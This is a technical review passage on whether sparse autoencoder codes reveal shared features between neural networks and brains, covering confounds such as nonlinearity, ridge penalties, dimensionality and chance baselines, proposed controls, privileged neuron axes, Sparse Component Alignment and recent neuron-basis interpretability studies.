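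The same study shows that a latent's label can be misleading. The models for language areas most often selected two latents, one of which fires on the first token of any text. Its average over a sentence falls as the number of tokens rises, because it is active on only one of them. All the sentences had the same number of words, so this average effectively recorded whether a sentence contained rare words, which the tokenizer splits into several pieces. The latent therefore helped predict brain responses for a reason unrelated to what the network represents at the first token.

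*Back to the Feature* applies SAEs and Lasso to recordings from electrodes placed directly on the brain, which track activity far more quickly than fMRI. People listened to a spoken story while the electrodes recorded from two language areas, one in the temporal lobe and one in the frontal lobe. In an analysis of dense embeddings, the same dimensions seemed to matter in both areas and at all times, whereas different sets of SAE latents emerged for the two areas and for the periods before and after a word began. The reported benefit is again a finer description of the brain's responses rather than more accurate prediction.

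This result is hard to reconcile with the fMRI evidence. Lepori and colleagues used the latents selected for one voxel to predict another. The predictions were almost as good when the second voxel was in a different language region (0.50) as when it was in the same one (0.51), which suggests that the regions share most of their features. The electrodes may detect brief differences that fMRI blurs together. But Lasso could also create apparent differences, because when two latents carry nearly the same information, it may keep one for the first area and the other for the second. Repeating the selection on two halves of the recordings from a single area would show how often this happens. Testing whether the latents chosen for one area also predict the other would show whether the two sets carry different information.

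## Other explanations for a higher score, and the controls that separate them

An SAE adds dimensions to a layer's activity, applies a nonlinear step, rescales each direction and drops whatever its dictionary cannot rebuild. Any of these changes could raise an alignment score, even between networks without superposition. To find out which one is responsible, researchers need controls that make only some of the changes.

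### More predictors and a nonlinear step

A regression on an SAE's code usually has several times as many predictors as a regression on neurons. Extra predictors always improve the fit to the training stimuli, but useless ones lower the score on new stimuli because the regression fits noise with them. Longon and colleagues scored their regressions on held-out images, so the number of predictors cannot by itself explain their gains. The linear part of an encoder only computes weighted sums of neurons, which a regression on neurons can already do, so the gains must come from the nonlinear step or from side effects of the ridge penalty.

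Good predictions may not need many latents. Lepori and colleagues predicted voxel responses to sentences about as well from an average of 18 latents per voxel as from the dense activity. But lasso selected those latents from a dictionary of about 32,000, so there were still many candidates to choose from.

A sparse autoencoder's nonlinearity can raise the score without separating any features. Suppose a neuron's activity equals the size of a face, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a voxel responds fully to any face larger than 0.5 and not to smaller ones. There is no superposition here, but the best linear prediction from the neuron has a correlation of only 0.87 with the voxel. If we add two latents that stay at zero until the face reaches 0.45 and 0.55 respectively, then grow with its size, their difference has a correlation of 0.98 with the voxel. This relative gain of 14% is about the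 size of the one Longon and colleagues found when they predicted voxels from ResNet50.

This example does not require a learned dictionary, so the natural control is a set of random nonlinear features tuned for prediction. The experimenter multiplies the neuron activations by a random matrix, adds random offsets and sets negative values to zero, then uses a validation set to choose the offsets and sparsity level that best predict the target. If these features predict the target for new stimuli as well as the SAE's latents do, the gain does not depend on what the SAE learned.

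Comparing the SAE code with a dense code of equal width tests whether sparsity matters. The dense code comes from an autoencoder with as many latents as the SAE but no limit on how many are active. Training this autoencoder only to reconstruct the neurons would make it a poor control, because it could copy the positive part of each neuron into one latent and the negative part into another. It should instead be trained to predict the target on separate data, and so should the SAE.

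### The ridge penalty

The ridge penalty favours directions in which the source's activity varies strongly. With $n$ training stimuli and a penalty $\alpha$, it keeps roughly the fraction

$$\frac{n\lambda}{n\lambda+\alpha}$$

of the true effect of a direction with variance $\lambda$. Suppose a voxel depends equally on two directions, one with variance 1 and the other with variance 0.01, and $\alpha/n$ is 0.01. The regression keeps 99% of the first effect and 50% of the second, and its prediction has a correlation of 0.95 with the voxel's true response. If the two directions had equal variance, the correlation would be 1. Rescaling alone can therefore produce a relative gain of 5%, more than the 3.5% that Longon and colleagues found for the ViT.

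A smaller penalty would solve this problem only if there were little noise. In the brain experiment, each regression had about 8,000 training photographs and, for ResNet50, 2,048 neurons. Suppose the noise ceiling is 0.57, so that about 32% of a voxel's variance is signal, and a perfect set of weights could predict all of that signal. With no penalty, errors in the estimated weights would reduce the variance explained on new photographs to about 9%. The penalty is essential for voxels. It matters much less when comparing two image networks, where there are 40,000 training images and no measurement noise.

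*A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment* (2023) gives a general expression for the expected prediction error as a sum over the directions of the source's activity. Each direction contributes its share of the target's variance, multiplied by an error that depends on the amount of training data. Even a network that represents all the right features can score poorly if the brain's signal lies along directions in which the network's activity varies little.

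Variance is also a poor guide to which features matter. *Representation Biases* describes networks that represent simpler or more common features more strongly than others. An SAE can increase or reduce this imbalance. If it splits one feature into four latents that fire together, the regression can spread the weight over all four, which cuts that feature's penalty to a quarter. A latent for a rare feature has little variance, so it is still penalized heavily.

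Whitening the neurons, which gives every direction the same variance, tests whether differences in scale explain a higher score. Longon and colleagues tried 17 penalty settings, but these change only the overall strength of the penalty, not the balance between directions. Whitening can overcorrect, because it amplifies directions that contain mostly noise. A fairer comparison would try several degrees of rescaling and choose among them using validation data.

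### Dimensionality and brain prediction

The number of directions in which a network's activity varies may affect how well it predicts brain activity, regardless of superposition. In *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, Elmoznino and Bonner (2024) measured the effective dimension of 568 layers from convolutional networks on 10,000 natural images. Effective dimension is $\gamma$ in the formula of Chun and colleagues. They then used the layers to predict 168 recordings from IT, a high-level visual area in monkeys.

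Layers with a higher effective dimension predicted new responses better. The relationship held for the same layer across networks, a comparison that keeps depth and the number of neurons constant, and it held among untrained networks. It also appeared in human fMRI and with RSA, which fits no weights. It was absent in the data from monkey primary visual cortex, where the stimuli were simple textures.

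SAE codes may also score higher because sparse latents are often only weakly correlated. This can give a code a much higher effective dimension than the neurons, and so a better chance of covering whatever the brain represents. The number of latents overstates the effective dimension, however. Guo and colleagues estimated an effective dimension of about 1,200 for roughly 6,700 semantic latents. The dense activity still predicted the brain better in their study, so a wide code does not guarantee a higher score.

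Effective dimension is easy to change without changing what a network represents. Whitening, for example, raises it to its maximum without adding information. In a preprint, Conwell and colleagues found no relationship between effective dimension and brain prediction across networks of very different designs. Elmoznino and Bonner replied that design affects effective dimension in ways unrelated to learning. They also objected that Conwell and colleagues had included variation across image positions in the measure, whereas they themselves had averaged over positions first.

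Later work suggests that it matters which dimensions a network has as well as how many. When Chen and Bonner (2025, *Universal dimensions of visual representation*) reduced each network to fewer than 10 of the dimensions it shared most with other networks, its representational similarity to the brain hardly changed. Across the 162 models in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, those with more universal dimensions predicted monkey IT more accurately, with a correlation of 0.74.

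These results are compatible with a visual cortex that uses many dimensions. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* reports that variance is spread over nearly four orders of magnitude of dimensions, and that different people share these dimensions. A score dominated by the 10 strongest dimensions would miss most of them. The useful comparison for SAE codes is with dense features of similar effective dimension, such as partly whitened neurons.

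### Noise and average activity

Some of the variation in a network's activity may be unrelated to the features it shares with other networks. If 20% of each neuron's variance is independent noise, two neurons that otherwise match perfectly have a correlation of only 0.8. An SAE that discarded the noise would raise the correlation to 1 without separating any features.

There is some evidence for such noise. Bangachev and colleagues compared how language models and text embedding models represent common English words, in groups of 500 ordered from most to least frequent. The overlap between nearest neighbours fell as the words became rarer, roughly in proportion to one over the square root of their frequency. The trend remained among single-token words and within a single part of speech. Bangachev and colleagues attribute it to noise from limited training data, since the error of an average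 shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

An experimenter can test for denoising by replacing the source's neurons with the SAE's reconstruction of them, which has the original number of neurons but lacks whatever the SAE discarded. If the reconstruction scores as high as the latents, their extra width contributes nothing. In the language study of Guo and colleagues, the SAEs kept at least 95% of the variance, and the discarded part predicted brain responses with a correlation of only 0.031, so removing it could not have made much difference. Denoising is a more serious possibility in vision, where the separate SAEs trained by Thasarathan and colleagues left 20–30% of the variance unexplained.

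PCA is a simpler test because keeping only the strongest directions also removes weak, noisy ones. The number of directions has to be chosen by validation, because dropping too many removes signal and makes the SAE look better than it is. Subtracting the average activity needs its own control, because Bangachev and colleagues' gain from centring and rescaling dense activity recurred in other datasets and with other scores.

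### Latents that build new features

An SAE can also compute features that the network does not represent separately. In the earlier example of a network with separate directions for three colours and three shapes, suppose a voxel responds only to blue squares. A weighted sum of the network's directions predicts the voxel with a correlation of 0.71, whereas an SAE with one latent per combination predicts it perfectly. From the higher score, one could wrongly conclude that the network has a separate feature for blue squares.

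The usual measures of SAE quality cannot rule this out. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus et al., 2026) tested SAEs on three image networks, including DINOv2. A language model read captions of the image patches that activated a latent, wrote an explanation, and used it to predict the latent's activity on other images. Prediction accuracy did not correlate with standard measures such as reconstruction quality, nor did those measures correlate with one another. Even a perfect explanation would not rule this out, because a latent for "blue square" is easy to explain.

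The dictionary itself gives a better clue, because in the example the direction for blue squares is the sum of the directions for blue and for square. Leask and colleagues looked for such sums by training a second SAE on the first one's dictionary. An experimenter could replace each latent that breaks down this way with its components and recompute the alignment score. If the gain disappeared, it probably came from combinations the SAE had built.

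### What a random SAE rules out

The random SAEs of Longon and colleagues apply the same TopK step as the trained SAEs, but to randomly weighted sums of the neurons. If the trained code predicts a target better than the random code does, width, sparsity and an arbitrary nonlinear step at the settings used are not enough to explain the trained code's score.

The trained SAE could still score higher for reasons unrelated to superposition. A random code may preserve less of the neurons' information. Korznikov and colleagues measured this in a language model by freezing an SAE's encoder at its random starting weights and training the rest. With 160 latents active on average, the decoder reconstructed 60% of the variance in the activity, compared with 85% when they trained the whole SAE. A fairer random control would keep enough additional latents active for a linear decoder to reconstruct as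 much from it as from the trained code.

A random SAE also has no learned offset to cancel the average activity, so its code can be nearly constant across images. If the average accounted for 90% of the squared length of a typical activity pattern, about half of the latents in the random SAE's top 1% would be the same for any two images. Subtracting each neuron's mean activity first would remove this disadvantage.

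Matching scores need a different control. Longon and colleagues paired the random latents of one network with the trained latents of the other, which shows how high a score can get by choosing the best partners among sparse, non-negative values. Independent component analysis (ICA) can test whether the trained SAEs separated features in superposition or only undid a rotation, which the random-latent control does not show. ICA searches for directions whose activities are statistically independent, and finds no more of them than there are neurons. If ICA raised the matching score between two ViTs as much as the SAEs did, the gain would not require more features than neurons.

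### Partly random SAEs

Korznikov and colleagues designed their controls to test how researchers evaluate SAEs in general. In one control they fixed the encoder, and in another they fixed the dictionary at random directions and trained the encoder. In a "soft-frozen" version, each dictionary direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. Most of the SAEs had 73,728 latents and were trained on one layer of Gemma 2 2B.

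The soft-frozen SAEs came close to the fully trained ones on every test. They explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for the trained SAEs, and a language model could describe their latents almost as easily, with a score of 0.88 compared with 0.90. Even when the directions were random and completely fixed, the best single latent identified concepts such as the topic of a news story with an accuracy of 0.70, the same as in a trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that a large enough dictionary will contain some latents that correlate with a concept by chance. The best-matching units of Mao and colleagues could also match by chance, because they were chosen from more than 700,000 candidates for each voxel.

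The soft-frozen result is weaker evidence than it seems, because those directions are far from random after training. Among 73,728 random directions in a space of 2,304 neurons, the one closest to a given feature typically has a cosine similarity of 0.09 with it. Under the constraint, training can raise this to 0.67. Fixing the dictionary completely produced much larger differences. The variance explained fell to 58%, and the score on a test of editing one fact about an entity without changing others fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62.

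The fixed-dictionary SAE from Korznikov and colleagues would be a useful control for alignment scores, though they did not compute such scores themselves. Its dictionary contains no learned features, but its encoder learns to select latents efficiently, so it preserves more relevant information than an entirely random code might. If it predicted voxels as well as a trained SAE, there would be little reason to attribute the trained SAE's score to its learned dictionary.

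### A matching task with known answers

Comparisons of alignment scores are hard to interpret because a higher score is not always more accurate. Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, avoided this problem by using tasks with correct answers. In one task, a language model reads a theorem in the proof language Lean 4 and has to find the same theorem among candidates written for another proof system. Yang and colleagues ranked the candidates by how similar their activity in Gemma 2 9B was to that of the Lean theorem, using either dense activity or SAE codes. In the table, a score of 1 means that the correct candidate always came first, and a method that always ranked it second would score 0.5.

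| Task | Dense activity | Dense, centred, main direction removed | Random dictionary, weighted | SAE code, unweighted | SAE code, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean 4 to Isabelle | 0.912 | 0.926 | 0.865 | 0.882 | 0.961 |
| Lean 4 to HOL Light | 0.539 | 0.531 | 0.349 | 0.493 | 0.898 |
| Lean 4 to Metamath | 0.210 | 0.151 | 0.146 | 0.095 | 0.661 |
| Chinese to English terms | 0.650 | 0.760 | 0.533 | 0.404 | 0.754 |
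| Mouse to human anatomy | 0.812 | 0.864 | 0.788 | 0.801 | 0.886 |

The weighting gives more influence to latents that fire on few symbols. With this weighting, the trained SAE scored higher than dense activity on every task, while a random dictionary of the same width and sparsity always scored lower. The learned features therefore contribute something beyond width, sparsity and weighting. Whitened dense activity also scored lower than the weighted SAE code on most tasks. For the Chinese terms, however, centring the dense activity and removing one direction was enough to match the SAE.

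Learned features did not help without the weighting either. The SAE code scored below dense activity in 15 of 18 comparisons and above it by at most 0.012 in the other three. For their nearest-neighbour results, Bangachev and colleagues deleted every latent that fired on more than 10% of the data. This is a crude form of the same weighting and could account for much of their gain. A regression learns its own weights, so it does not need this correction.

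This study used a single network and a single SAE to process both symbols, so it did not test whether two separately trained dictionaries correspond. Its results are good evidence that a trained dictionary can contain more useful information than a random one.

### Scores that rise by chance

Linear CKA has a positive baseline for unrelated systems because it adds up squared covariances, and with a limited number of stimuli these are never exactly zero. For two unrelated systems with $d$ uncorrelated neurons of variance 1 and $n$ stimuli, Gröger and colleagues show that the squares add up to about $d^2/n$. The same sum for one system compared with itself is about $d+d^2/n$, so the expected score is

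$$\frac{d^2/n}{d+d^2/n}=\frac{d}{n+d}.$$

With 10,000 stimuli, the baseline is 0.17 for 2,048 neurons and 0.62 for 16,384 latents. Real activity has correlated dimensions, which lowers the baseline. Nearest-neighbour overlap has a baseline of $k/(n-1)$ for $k$ neighbours and $n$ stimuli, regardless of width.

When researchers report the best score among all layer pairs, depth also inflates scores, though more slowly than width does. Gröger and colleagues show that the excess due to chance grows at most with the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs. For independent scores, going from 144 pairs to 2,304 raises the expected maximum by less than one standard deviation. The effect is small when there are many stimuli, but deeper networks also tend to be wider, so the two biases often occur together.

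Their correction estimates the baseline from the data, by shuffling the stimuli of one system and computing the score again. After 200 shuffles, they sort the 200 shuffled scores together with the real one and take the 191st as the threshold $\tau$, which unrelated systems exceed at most 5% of the time. For a score $s$ with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\!\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

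Calibration could reverse a comparison between neurons and codes. Suppose CKA is 0.60 on neurons with a threshold of 0.43, and 0.95 on codes with a threshold of 0.94. The calibrated scores are 0.30 for neurons and 0.17 for codes. When researchers report the best of many layer pairs, they have to apply each shuffle to all layers of one network and find the best pair again, because correcting each pair separately would leave the inflation from choosing the maximum.

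Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of image and language models, using 1,024 pictures paired with text. Before calibration, linear CKA had a correlation of 0.86 with the language models' ability. Calibration reduced this to 0.45, so chance accounted for much of the apparent convergence but perhaps not all of it. The correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85.

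Bangachev and colleagues object that formulas for independent random numbers may not apply to real networks, whose activity is highly structured. They suggest that wider networks align better because their feature directions interfere less. The objection applies to the formula $d/(n+d)$ but not to the shuffling method, which keeps the structure of each system's activity. Chance and lower interference could both raise the scores of wider networks. Calibration removes only the part due to chance, so an advantage from lower interference would remain.

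Shuffling preserves each code's width, sparsity and non-negative values, so it accounts for inflation from all three. It cannot detect a gain from a nonlinear step, a better scale or newly built features, because these all depend on the correct pairing of stimuli. This control is less necessary for regression on held-out data, where unrelated predictors should score about zero. Lepori and colleagues still included a version of it, predicting voxels from mismatched features, and both dense and sparse features did better than the mismatched ones. Shuffling individual items is valid only if they are interchangeable, so stimuli that come in groups, such as sentences from the same story, need shuffles that preserve the grouping.

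### Controls in the vision studies

The table's last column covers the vision studies by Longon, Liu, Bangachev, Mao and their colleagues, which used SAE codes, and the calibration study by Gröger and colleagues, which used dense activity.

| Control | What it excludes if the trained code still scores higher | Vision results that included it |
|---|---|---|
| Random SAE of the same shape | Width, sparsity and an arbitrary nonlinear step at the same settings | Longon and colleagues, for networks and voxels |
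| Random nonlinear features tuned for prediction | Generic nonlinear expansion | None |
| SAE with a fixed random dictionary | A trained encoder without learned feature directions | None |
| Dense code of equal width, trained on the target | Learned nonlinear prediction without sparsity | None |
| Centred and rescaled neurons | Average activity and differences in overall strength | Bangachev and colleagues, in a separate experiment |
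| Whitened neurons | Unequal scale under a ridge penalty, and dominant directions | None |
| Leading PCA directions | Removal of weak, noisy directions | None |
| ICA | Rotated neuron axes, for matching scores | None |
| SAE reconstruction as the source | Removal of activity that the SAE cannot rebuild | None; Liu and colleagues used it as the target |
| Shuffled stimuli | Chance agreement from width, sparsity or the choice of the best match | Bangachev and colleagues, for matched latents; Gröger and colleagues, for dense activity |
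| Latents replaced by their components | Combinations that the SAE has built | None |

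## When the neuron axes themselves carry meaning

Replacing neurons with sparse codes treats the neurons as an arbitrary set of coordinates. That would be a mistake if separately trained networks, or different people's brains, had similarly tuned single units. This shared tuning would itself be a similarity between the two systems, and an SAE would discard it by re-expressing the activity. Mixing would also lower scores less than the formulas for independent mixing predict, so sparse codes would have less to correct.

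### How related mixing changes the scores

Suppose each neuron in system $b$ is partly a copy of a neuron in system $a$:

$$A_b=\rho A_a+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,B,$$

where $A_a$ and $B$ contain independent Gaussian weights. The number $\rho$ is the correlation between a neuron and its partial copy. Averaging the numerator and the denominator of linear CKA separately, as for independent mixing, gives

$$\text{CKA}\approx\rho^2+(1-\rho^2)\,\frac{m}{m+n+1}.$$

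The regression score has the same form, with $m/n$ as the last factor. The table gives the results of both formulas for two systems that each compress the same 1,000 features into 100 neurons.

| Correlation $\rho$ between corresponding neurons | Linear CKA | Regression $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 0.7 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

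Every neuron in this model mixes all 1,000 features, even when $\rho$ is 0.9. Two networks can match well neuron by neuron because they share the same mixtures, so a high matching score is no evidence that their neurons represent single features. A correlation of $\rho = 0.3$ would be far above chance in a matching test, but would give a CKA of only 0.17.

Related mixing could also correct some of the reversed rankings. In the earlier example, a system with 449 neurons had an expected CKA of 0.20 with a 150-neuron system that had all the same features, and 0.22 with a 449-neuron system that shared only 70% of them. If the 150 neurons are exact copies of neurons in the first system, and the other 449-neuron system has the same weights for the shared features as the first, the scores become 0.65 and 0.56, which is the right order. But a 449-neuron system that shared 90% of the features would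 score 0.84, so related mixing makes reversals less common but doesn't rule them out.

### Evidence for conserved tuning

A system has privileged axes if certain directions in its activity space, usually those of its neurons, recur in other systems. Rotating the activity space would then make the match worse. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, looked for such axes in several types of neural recording from different brain systems, and in convolutional networks trained on natural stimuli. They found consistent axes between individuals, between networks with different architectures and objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense. They also report that these axes require fewer active neurons and less wiring to later stages, and improve generalisation under biologically realistic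 constraints.

These results are evidence against fully independent mixing. But they come from a conference abstract that reports no effect sizes, so they don't show where real systems fall in the table.

Khosla also co-wrote the papers in which Longon and colleagues and Liu and colleagues argue for looking beyond individual neurons. The two positions are compatible if, in networks and brains, some features have their own neurons and the rest are stored in superposition. Liu and colleagues concede something close to this. They cite tuning that is "strikingly conserved" across individuals and species, from the complex cells of primary visual cortex, which respond to edges of a particular orientation, to face-selective cells. They also exclude from their random-mixing formula any networks whose mixing matrices are related because the networks share inductive biases, or built-in preferences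 for some solutions over others. This could exclude many networks, since two seeds of the same architecture have the same inductive biases.

Two brains can share a preference for faces without their individual face cells matching. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* summarises work by Chang and Tsao, who found that face cells encode identity along about 50 shared axes. Each cell responds to a weighted sum of positions on those axes. If the weights were random and the axes varied equally, a cell's best match among 200 face cells in another animal would typically correlate with it at a little under 0.4. A regression from the same 200 cells could predict the cell perfectly, apart from noise. The two animals would therefore get a low matching score even though they shared all their features and had more cells than features, and thus no superposition.

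Regression scores cannot show whether the units of two systems are tuned alike, because a regression can recombine the units. *A case for sparse positive alignment of neural systems* (2024) demonstrates this with face and scene selectivity. Ordinary regressions onto brain responses did not distinguish a network whose units were tuned along the same axes as the brain from one whose units were not. The paper proposes restricting the mapping, because the usual mix of positive and negative weights on every unit can drastically change the feature space.

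Networks may share axes because the step that sets negative values to zero acts on each neuron separately. *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* tests this explanation on small image classifiers. A term added to the training loss pushed each network towards or away from the axes of a reference network, as measured by soft matching. Networks pushed towards the reference classified images better.

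This fits the idea that some axes suit the nonlinear step better than others. But soft matching also rises when two networks share more features, so the extra term may have taught the network which features the reference represents as well as how it arranges them across its neurons. Pushing a second group of networks towards a rotated copy of the reference would separate these effects. The rotated copy contains the same information, so any advantage of the original over the copy would have to come from its axes.

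### Sparse Component Alignment

Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla (2025), in *Sparse Components Distinguish Visual Pathways & Their Alignment to Neural Networks*, built a score that depends on the axes. They wanted to explain why networks trained only to classify objects predict three pathways in the higher visual cortex about equally well, even though the pathways have different functions. The ventral stream serves object recognition, the lateral stream serves social and motion perception, and the dorsal stream guides action.

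Their method, Sparse Component Alignment (SCA), starts with a table $D$ of responses, with one row per picture and one column per voxel or network unit. Bayesian non-negative matrix factorisation approximates it as

$$D\approx RW,$$

where $R$ gives the response of each of 20 components to each picture, and $W$ gives the weight of each component in each voxel. Neither table may contain negative numbers, and the method's prior assumptions favour values close to zero. PCA would describe a rotated copy of the data with the same components, but this factorisation generally finds different ones.

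The procedure is partly random, so Marvi and colleagues ran it 50 times for each of four people from the Natural Scenes Dataset. They did the same with the activity of seven image networks. For each run, they recorded which component responded most strongly to each picture. The image connectivity matrix contains, for every pair of pictures, the share of the 50 runs in which both had the same strongest component. The SCA score is the correlation between two systems' matrices over all pairs of pictures. Like RSA, it compares stimuli with one another, so it doesn't need to pair components across systems.

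To test the method, they simulated data from known sparse components and rotated it by between 2.25 and 9 degrees in each of a growing number of two-dimensional planes. SCA fell as the angle or the number of planes increased, while RSA between the original and every rotated version stayed high. This confirms that SCA is sensitive to rotation, as they designed it to be. But part of the drop may instead occur because rotating sparse, non-negative data produces negative values, which the factorisation cannot represent.

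The next table gives the scores for AlexNet, an early convolutional network.

| Score | Ventral | Lateral | Dorsal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, trained network | 0.180 | 0.179 | 0.232 |
| Linear regression, untrained network | 0.091 | 0.096 | 0.120 |
| RSA, trained network | 0.347 | 0.222 | 0.199 |
| SCA, trained network | 0.187 | 0.047 | 0.058 |

SCA scores are lower than RSA scores in every stream, but SCA distinguishes the ventral stream from the lateral one more sharply. The ventral score is four times the lateral score with SCA, 1.6 times with RSA, and about equal to it with regression. In the lateral and dorsal streams, the trained network scored little better with SCA than an untrained one. The other trained networks showed a similar pattern.

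To interpret these scores, suppose each component is the strongest for 50 of the 1,000 pictures that everyone saw, which gives 20 groups of pictures. Suppose also that two systems agree exactly on some of these groups and divide the remaining pictures independently. A score of 0.187 then corresponds to between three and four shared groups, and the lateral and dorsal scores correspond to about one each. This conversion is only rough because real runs differ from one another, which blurs the groups.

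Marvi and colleagues conclude that units in image networks share tuning with category-selective neurons in the ventral stream, but another of their results counts against this. When they paired the 20 components of each network one to one with those of each stream and averaged the correlations, a more direct test of shared tuning, the score was modest in all three streams. The sharp contrast therefore depends partly on how the connectivity matrix groups pictures, as they acknowledge, and not only on the components. The axes here are also those of patches of cortex, since each voxel pools many nerve cells. A voxel can respond selectively to faces because face cells cluster together, regardless of how each cell is tuned.

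The low lateral and dorsal scores could also partly reflect unstable components. In the dorsal stream, only two components were consistent across the four people, compared with five in each of the other streams. If the factorisation divides the pictures differently in each person, no network can score well against all of them. This explanation is less convincing for the lateral stream, which had as many consistent components as the ventral stream. Comparing two people's connectivity matrices for the same stream would show how high a network's score could go.

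Sparse Component Alignment (SCA) and SAEs both use sparse codes, but for opposite purposes. An SAE widens the activity to separate features, whereas SCA reduces thousands of voxels to 20 components and then keeps only the identity of the strongest one for each picture. A photograph of people eating might count as a face picture, with no record of the food. This description is too narrow to recover features from superposition or to count how many features two systems share. It can show whether their dominant groupings agree. For that purpose, a score that drops for two of the three streams may be more informative than one that rises for all of them.

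### The return to neurons in language models

In 2026, several groups argued that researchers had given up on single neurons in language models too soon. These neurons are the hidden units of the MLP, the part of each layer that applies a nonlinear function to each unit separately. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that these neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents for tracing which parts of a model cause a given output.

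In October 2026, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, proposed in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition is the wrong explanation for most polysemantic neurons. The paper treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. These percentages depend on the threshold below which activations are ignored and on what counts as one job.

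Cammarata attributes most of the remaining confusion to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron that detects one pattern comes to detect neighbouring ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" might call the neuron polysemantic. On this account, the patterns a neuron detects developed from one another, whereas superposition would combine unrelated features simply because they seldom interfere.

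Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass of a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. Research agents wrote a short description of each neuron, which a second model used to distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That test is fairly easy. In a harder test, using the descriptions to simulate each neuron's activity word by word repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

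The sparsity result varies between models. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to stay within the same 2.9% loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. This kind of sparsity is weak evidence about mixing, because a neuron that is rarely needed can still respond to several unrelated things.

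*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what activates neurons and what they add to the model's output. In the cases sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" when a prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, or about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but its output is the same in both cases.

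However, an alignment score compares the activity that inputs produce. Suppose the "John" neuron responds equally to texts about hacking tools and texts about the Gospels, and a second network has a separate neuron for each topic. If the two kinds of text vary independently and equally, the "John" neuron's correlation with each of those neurons is 0.71, the same as if it combined the topics arbitrarily. An SAE that separated the topics would raise the matching score to 1. The higher score is more faithful only if the relevant feature is the topic rather than the name that the model is about to produce.

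### From language models to image networks

Cammarata's essay also has direct evidence from vision. The best-known polysemantic neuron, which responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, came from an image network, and early researchers found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1. Cammarata retrained this network at the same size and on the same data, with ordinary improvements to its architecture, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are now easy to interpret. Across a 300-fold range of sizes, smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, rather than neurons that combined unrelated things.

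If this holds for other convolutional networks, it would fit the drop in ResNet50's matching score when codes replaced neurons at the intermediate layer. It is harder to reconcile with the rise at the deep layer, unless interpretable neurons can differ between networks. They can, because two networks may group the same things differently. One network might have a neuron for cars and vans and another for lorries and buses, while a second network has one for vans and lorries and another for buses and cars. All four neurons are easy to describe, but if the four kinds of vehicle vary independently and with equal variance, each neuron's correlation with either neuron in the other network is only 0.5.

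An SAE with a latent for each kind of vehicle would raise that score to 1, provided each network's layer had other neurons that distinguished the kinds. The gain would look like evidence of superposition, although neither network had combined unrelated features. Shared axes also need not be interpretable, since two networks could converge on the same obscure mixtures. Interpretability and agreement between networks therefore need separate tests.

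The findings on language models also apply to a different kind of activity from the one used in most of the transformer comparisons. Longon and colleagues used the residual stream of ViTs, and Liu and colleagues used the residual stream and the vectors that MLPs add to it. Neither has a nonlinear step that acts on each coordinate separately. Rotating a transformer's residual stream and adjusting every matrix that reads from it or writes to it would leave the network's behaviour unchanged, apart from the effects of normalisation steps that treat coordinates individually. Little would therefore push two training runs towards the same coordinates there, however clean their MLP neurons are.

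In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that superposition is likely in the residual stream but unlikely in the MLP neurons. The residual stream needs compression more, and superposition everywhere would create too much interference. The work of correcting the resulting errors would probably outweigh the benefit. If Linsefors is right, SAEs are a reasonable tool for the activity these comparisons used, but a comparison of MLP neurons might not need them.

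The same pair of networks can supply both kinds of activity, so an experimenter need not choose between these views in advance. Each layer of ViT-B/16 has 768 residual coordinates and 3,072 MLP neurons. An experimenter could match the MLP neurons of two models trained from different seeds, then keep only the strongest activations for each image and match the neurons again, and compare both scores with those of SAE codes from the same neurons. The second step makes the activity sparse without learning a dictionary. If it raised the score as much as the SAE did, the learned directions would not be responsible for the gain.
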